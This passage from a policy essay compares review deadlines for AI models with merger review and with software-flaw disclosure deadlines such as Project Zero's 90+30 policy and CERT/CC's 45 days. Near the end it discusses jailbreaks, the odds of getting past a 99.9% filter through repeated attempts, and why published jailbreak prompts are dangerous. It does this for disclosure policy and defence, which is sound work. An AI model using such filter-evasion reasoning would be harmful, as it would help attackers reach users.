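Some of the delay comes after the decision. The Commission increasingly clears a merger on the condition that the companies find an approved buyer for the business they are selling before they merge. In Phase I cases with this condition between 2019 and 2025, the Commission approved the buyer an average of 5.3 months after clearance.

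A reviewer can also set a target for time that the formal limit does not count. The British competition authority now aims to finish pre-notification talks within 40 working days, compared with a previous average of 65, according to A&O Shearman's *Fast or Slow Lane*. The target is not binding, and the authority says meeting it depends on the companies' cooperation.

Early talks should delay an AI developer less than they delay merging companies. Companies in pre-notification talks have usually signed their deal and are waiting to complete it. A developer can show a reviewer early versions of a model while still training the final one, so ten months of such access might not delay the launch at all. But an outsider who saw only the official 30 days would badly underestimate how long a thorough review takes, and might then support a limit that no reviewer could meet without early access. Publishing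 the date of first access as well as the official start would prevent this mistake.

### Stopping the clock as leverage

The EU's experience gives little support to the idea that the power to stop the clock lets a reviewer under a release default win the concessions it would get under a hold default. Stopping the clock does postpone the day when the release default takes effect.

The Commission stopped the clock in both of the Phase II cases that ended in 2025, and in one of them the companies also agreed to an extension. The two formal reviews averaged 7.1 months. Without the stops they should have averaged less than six, so the stops probably added about a month to each. The extra time may have given the Commission useful information, but it cleared both mergers without remedies. These mergers may have been harmless, and two cases are too few to rule out that stopping the clock affects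 the outcome of others.

The Commission's leverage comes mainly from its power to prohibit a merger. Stopping the clock protects that power by preventing a company from withholding documents until the deadline passes. The American agencies, which need a court to block a merger, get most of their leverage from the second request. They lost some of that leverage when companies decided that full compliance was less trouble than a timing agreement.

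Stopping the clock for missing information also gives the reviewer less control than it seems to, because the company can restart the clock by answering. Suppose the reviewer of an AI model has a 30-day limit and stops the clock on day 25 to ask for test logs. If the developer sends them the next day, it loses one day of sales, and avoiding that loss isn't worth accepting a filter the reviewer wants that would cost two weeks of sales. The reviewer gains leverage only if it can reject the logs as incomplete and keep the clock stopped. If the developer expects the clock to stay stopped for a month, it will accept the filter.

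Who decides whether an answer is complete therefore matters more than the power to stop the clock. A law could require the reviewer to list the missing items in writing when it stops the clock, and let an arbiter restart the clock within a few days if the developer has supplied them. The reviewer would then be protected from stalling by the developer but couldn't extend the review at will.

Such a safeguard would be especially important under OpenAI's blueprint. If Congress added a power to stop the clock, that would be CAISI's only way to delay a model it considered dangerous, and its staff would be tempted to find gaps in the developer's answers. A reviewer that could object openly would have less need to look for such gaps.

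## Software flaw disclosure, where the outside reviewer sets the deadline

Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's software usually can't stop the company from selling the software, but they can publish how the flaw works. Many report the flaw to the company privately and announce that they will publish the details after a fixed period, whether or not the company has fixed it. The default when the period ends is publication, which exposes the company's customers to attack and the company to their complaints.

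When a product is released by default at the end of a review period, a developer that answers questions slowly gets less scrutiny before release. In software flaw disclosure, a company that is slow to repair a flaw risks having the researcher publish it before the repair is ready. The researcher can set the publication date without a law or contract. An evaluator that signs a nondisclosure agreement, as METR did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives up much of this power to decide when to publish.

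Publication can also hurt users, who had no part in the delay. A researcher who cares about them would rather not publish, and a company that knows this may ignore the deadline. The deadline therefore works only if companies believe the researcher will publish.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. According to a policy explanation that the team has since updated (Google Project Zero, 2019), its researchers had spent more than a decade letting companies choose when to publish flaws. Many repairs took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

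Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a company 90 days to release a patch, an update that repairs the flaw. If the company meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. For example, if the patch comes out on day 47, the team publishes on day 77. If there is no patch after 90 days, the team publishes at once.

A company that can promise a patch by day 104 may ask for a 14-day grace period. According to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero bug reporting rules softened*, Google introduced this in 2015 after Microsoft and Apple complained that Google had exposed flaws in their systems too soon. In some cases, a company's regular monthly update was due just after the deadline. Unlike refiling with CFIUS, the grace period is available only once and requires the company to commit to finishing the patch.

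If attackers are already using a flaw, the company gets seven days, plus a possible three-day grace period. Secrecy protects users while only the researcher and the company know about a flaw, but much less once attackers know too.

Project Zero lists ten deadline extensions among 2,103 cases, or about 0.5%. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which stayed private for 216 days. This record makes Project Zero's threat to publish believable.

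### Changes to the schedule

Until 2019, the team could publish as soon as a company had released a patch. Willis (2020), announcing a new policy for the team, worried that pressure for speed encouraged companies to block the reported attack without fixing the underlying mistake, so that attackers could use the flaw again with a small change. For 2020, the team promised to wait the full 90 days even if a patch came early. Users would have 70 days before publication to install a patch released on day 20, but none if it was released on day 90.

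The team hoped this would reward fast repairs, but Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how long repairs took. Companies also kept objecting that the team published details before most users had installed the patch. In 2021 the team therefore set separate periods for writing a patch and installing it.

| When the company releases a patch | Publication until 2019 | Publication in 2020 | Publication since 2021 |
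| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 20 | As early as day 20 | Day 90 | Day 50 |
| Day 80 | As early as day 80 | Day 90 | Day 110 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | After day 100 | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| Later than day 104, or never | From day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |

Under the current rule, a company that can't promise a patch by day 104 loses 30 days of secrecy compared with one that patches on day 90. This gives companies a strong reason to finish in time, but little reason to finish on day 20 instead of day 80.

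In 2021 the team expected to cut the periods to 84 and 28 days the following year, and to keep shortening them gradually. The current periods are still 90 and 30 days, which suggests that a deadline most companies can meet is easier to introduce than to shorten.

The 2025 change addressed a delay that the 90 days don't cover. When a graphics chip maker fixes a flaw in its software, a phone manufacturer still has to include the fix in its own update, and the phone's owner has to install it. Willis (2025) calls the wait for the manufacturer the "upstream patch gap". Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now publishes the company's name, the affected product and the date the 90 days end, but no technical details. The phone manufacturer then knows to expect a fix and can ask for it.

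The gap is still hard to measure. As of 3 November, Google Project Zero's public list of these reports, *Reporting Transparency*, showed 57 repaired flaws for 2026. For 46 of them, the team didn't know when the repair had first reached a user's device.

### The shorter period at CERT/CC

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), based at Carnegie Mellon University, passes researchers' reports of software flaws to the companies concerned. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from that October it would publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not the company had released a patch. The period is still 45 days, and CERT/CC counts it from its first attempt to contact the company, so a company gains no time by ignoring its messages.

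CERT/CC's 45-day limit is half as long as Project Zero's but much more flexible. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are using the flaw, and later publication if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Companies can also negotiate the date. CERT/CC calls 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organization and doubts that a shorter one would help.

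A flexible period suits a reviewer that handles very different flaws, but it gives companies a reason to argue for more time. Project Zero avoids most of those arguments by giving nearly every company the same 90 days, but this means a one-line mistake gets as much time as a difficult redesign. When a company disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment, CERT/CC also publishes the company's statement, so a disagreement about the facts doesn't have to delay publication.

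### How often companies finish in time

Between February 2015 and July 2025, companies fixed 96.9% of the 1,927 flaws that Project Zero reported under its deadline on time, including the grace period. They fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 in the two-week grace period that followed. The team published details of the remaining 60 without a patch.

Based on the team's totals, companies fixed about 83% of flaws within 90 days in the months before the grace period existed, and about 85% afterward. Most of the improvement in the headline figure therefore came from the extra 14 days. Some companies may also have started aiming for day 104 once they knew it was available.

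Repairs got faster for a while. The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for those Project Zero reported in 2019 to 52 days for those it reported in 2021 (Schoen, 2022). The samples are small, and Project Zero's researchers choose what to examine, so the average may have fallen because they moved to products whose makers respond quickly.

Outsiders can see in more detail how the time is spent on open-source browsers, because the public code shows when a programmer adds a fix.

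| Browser or browser engine | Days from report to public repair | Days from public repair to release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 5.3 | 24.6 |
| Firefox | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| WebKit, used in Apple's Safari | 11.6 | 61.1 |

Across all three, writing the repair took about nine days and releasing it took another 37. A deadline can therefore save a lot of time without rushing the programmers, if it persuades a company to release security updates more often. Project Zero says that one company began releasing updates twice as often in response to the policy. Attackers can also study a repair in public code before users get it, so a long wait before release is dangerous.

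These figures don't show what companies would have done without a deadline. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies put its reports ahead of reports that have no deadline, which is one of the side effects of deadlines that Gersen described in government agencies. If a company fixes a flaw Project Zero reported 20 days sooner by leaving a worse one for another month, its users may be less safe.

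### Testing whether disclosure speeds repairs

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how quickly companies repaired flaws with and without public disclosure. It used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a company is to release a patch at a given moment if it hasn't already. Disclosure raised this likelihood nearly two and a half times.

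For example, if a company has a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while a flaw is secret, it has a 26% chance of releasing one within 30 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.4%, the chance within 30 days rises to 52%. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the work, estimated that instant disclosure speeds up a patch by almost 29 days.

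The researchers didn't assign flaws to disclosure at random, so flaws that became public may have differed in other ways from those that stayed secret. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the data and presented the plot as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity speeds repairs. A simple plot doesn't adjust for differences such as the flaws' severity, so it could conflict with the model even if the model is right. But the conflict is a reason to be less confident in the exact size of the effect. The data are also old, covering 2001 to 2003 according to the blog.

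The study found that companies hurry once a flaw is public, which makes the threat of publication worth taking seriously. It is weaker evidence about deadlines, because a company with 60 days left may behave differently. Arora and colleagues also found that companies responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. In the 2006 version, they suggested that CERT/CC's analysis and its good communication with companies might explain this. If so, a clear report from a trusted reviewer can speed a repair without changing the deadline.

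Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) point out in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* that the length of the protected period affects both the speed and the quality of a patch. Project Zero was concerned in 2020 that faster patches could be worse. Its counts of flaws fixed on time can't show whether they were, because an incomplete repair can still meet the deadline.

### Whether publication helps attackers

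Critics of deadlines object that publishing an unrepaired flaw lets criminals exploit it. Even when a patch exists, some organizations don't or can't install it before an attack. Research covered in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* found that in about nine of 15 months, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them. It also found that the timing of the release of exploit code, the software that carries out an attack, can give either side the advantage. This is a reason to withhold working exploit code for longer, but not necessarily to hide the flaw's existence.

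Project Zero argues that its reports usually describe only one part of an attack. Someone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw, and attackers can learn about a repaired flaw by studying the patch. The team therefore sees no substantial difference in how often attackers reuse flaws it published with and without a patch. This is the team's own account of a policy it wants to defend. The 30 days it added in 2021 were partly a concession to companies' fears that attackers would reuse published flaws.

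The team also argues that users are exposed only briefly, because a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline, but some recent cases don't fit. Project Zero reported two flaws in Google's Pixel phones on 17 March 2026, and Google hadn't fixed either by 3 November, 141 days after the deadline. Companies had fixed the flaws in 40 of the 46 reports on the 2026 list whose 90 days had ended. Five of the other six concerned Google's Android or Pixel products, so the threat of publication evidently doesn't always lead to a prompt fix, even at the company that employs the researchers.

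### Flaws without a patch

A jailbreak is harder to repair than most software flaws. A programmer can often correct the lines of code that let an attacker in, but a language model's response to a dangerous request depends on everything it learned in training. Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak with classifiers that it says stop nearly all such attempts.

A disclosure deadline for AI would need to define "fixed". If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through. The researcher and the developer could agree on what success rate counts as a repair and who will measure it. Otherwise, they could still be arguing on day 90 about whether the developer had met the deadline.

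Project Zero's rule for flaws that a company refuses to fix would be dangerous if applied to AI models. The team publishes the technical details as soon as the company says no patch is coming, because it takes this to mean that the company doesn't consider the flaw a security problem. An AI developer might give the same answer because it doesn't know how to fix the model. Publishing a jailbreak could then give every reader a working attack, since using one may take no more skill than copying a paragraph. Project Zero's argument that attackers must still build the rest of the attack would not apply.

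The 2025 change is a better fit. A researcher could announce within a week that a named model has a certain kind of flaw, and publish the prompt only after the developer has an adequate defense. Customers could restrict what they let the model do in the meantime. The developer would have less reason to hurry, because the worst details would stay secret until it found a defense. An independent body like CERT/CC could decide how long that secrecy is justified.

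The 30 days allowed for installing a patch would also need to change. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every customer at once, so users need no extra time. If users have downloaded the model, some copies will remain vulnerable however long the researcher waits to disclose the flaw.

### AI that finds more flaws than companies can repair

AI could make the 90-day deadline harder to meet by finding ordinary software flaws faster than companies can repair them. As of November 2026, Project Zero was still giving companies 90 days. Google Big Sleep, an AI-based search for flaws that Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind, joined the 2025 trial with the same deadline.

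A single vendor can already receive many reports at once. On 25 August 2026, Project Zero sent Apple 14, more than the 11 repaired flaws that Schoen counted from all of 2021. By 3 November, Apple had fixed four of the 14 and had 20 days left to fix the rest. The list doesn't show how each flaw was found, so the burst may be unrelated to AI. The year's total of 107 reports was also well below the 199 repaired flaws from 2019.

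Suppose a company can repair 30 flaws in 90 days and an AI system reports 120 in a week. Under a uniform 90-day deadline, researchers would publish 90 unrepaired flaws. If they instead reported 30 flaws every 90 days, the company wouldn't hear about the last 30 for nine months. If attackers have similar AI systems, they may find those flaws first, which is a reason to shorten deadlines even though the company needs more time. Setting shorter deadlines for more severe flaws would at least get the company to repair the worst ones first.

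AI systems that write repairs could ease the backlog, and Project Zero already suggests patches for many of the flaws it reports. But in the browser data, writing the repair took only about nine of the 46 days between report and release. Even if AI eliminated those nine days, users would still wait about 37 days unless companies also tested and released updates faster.
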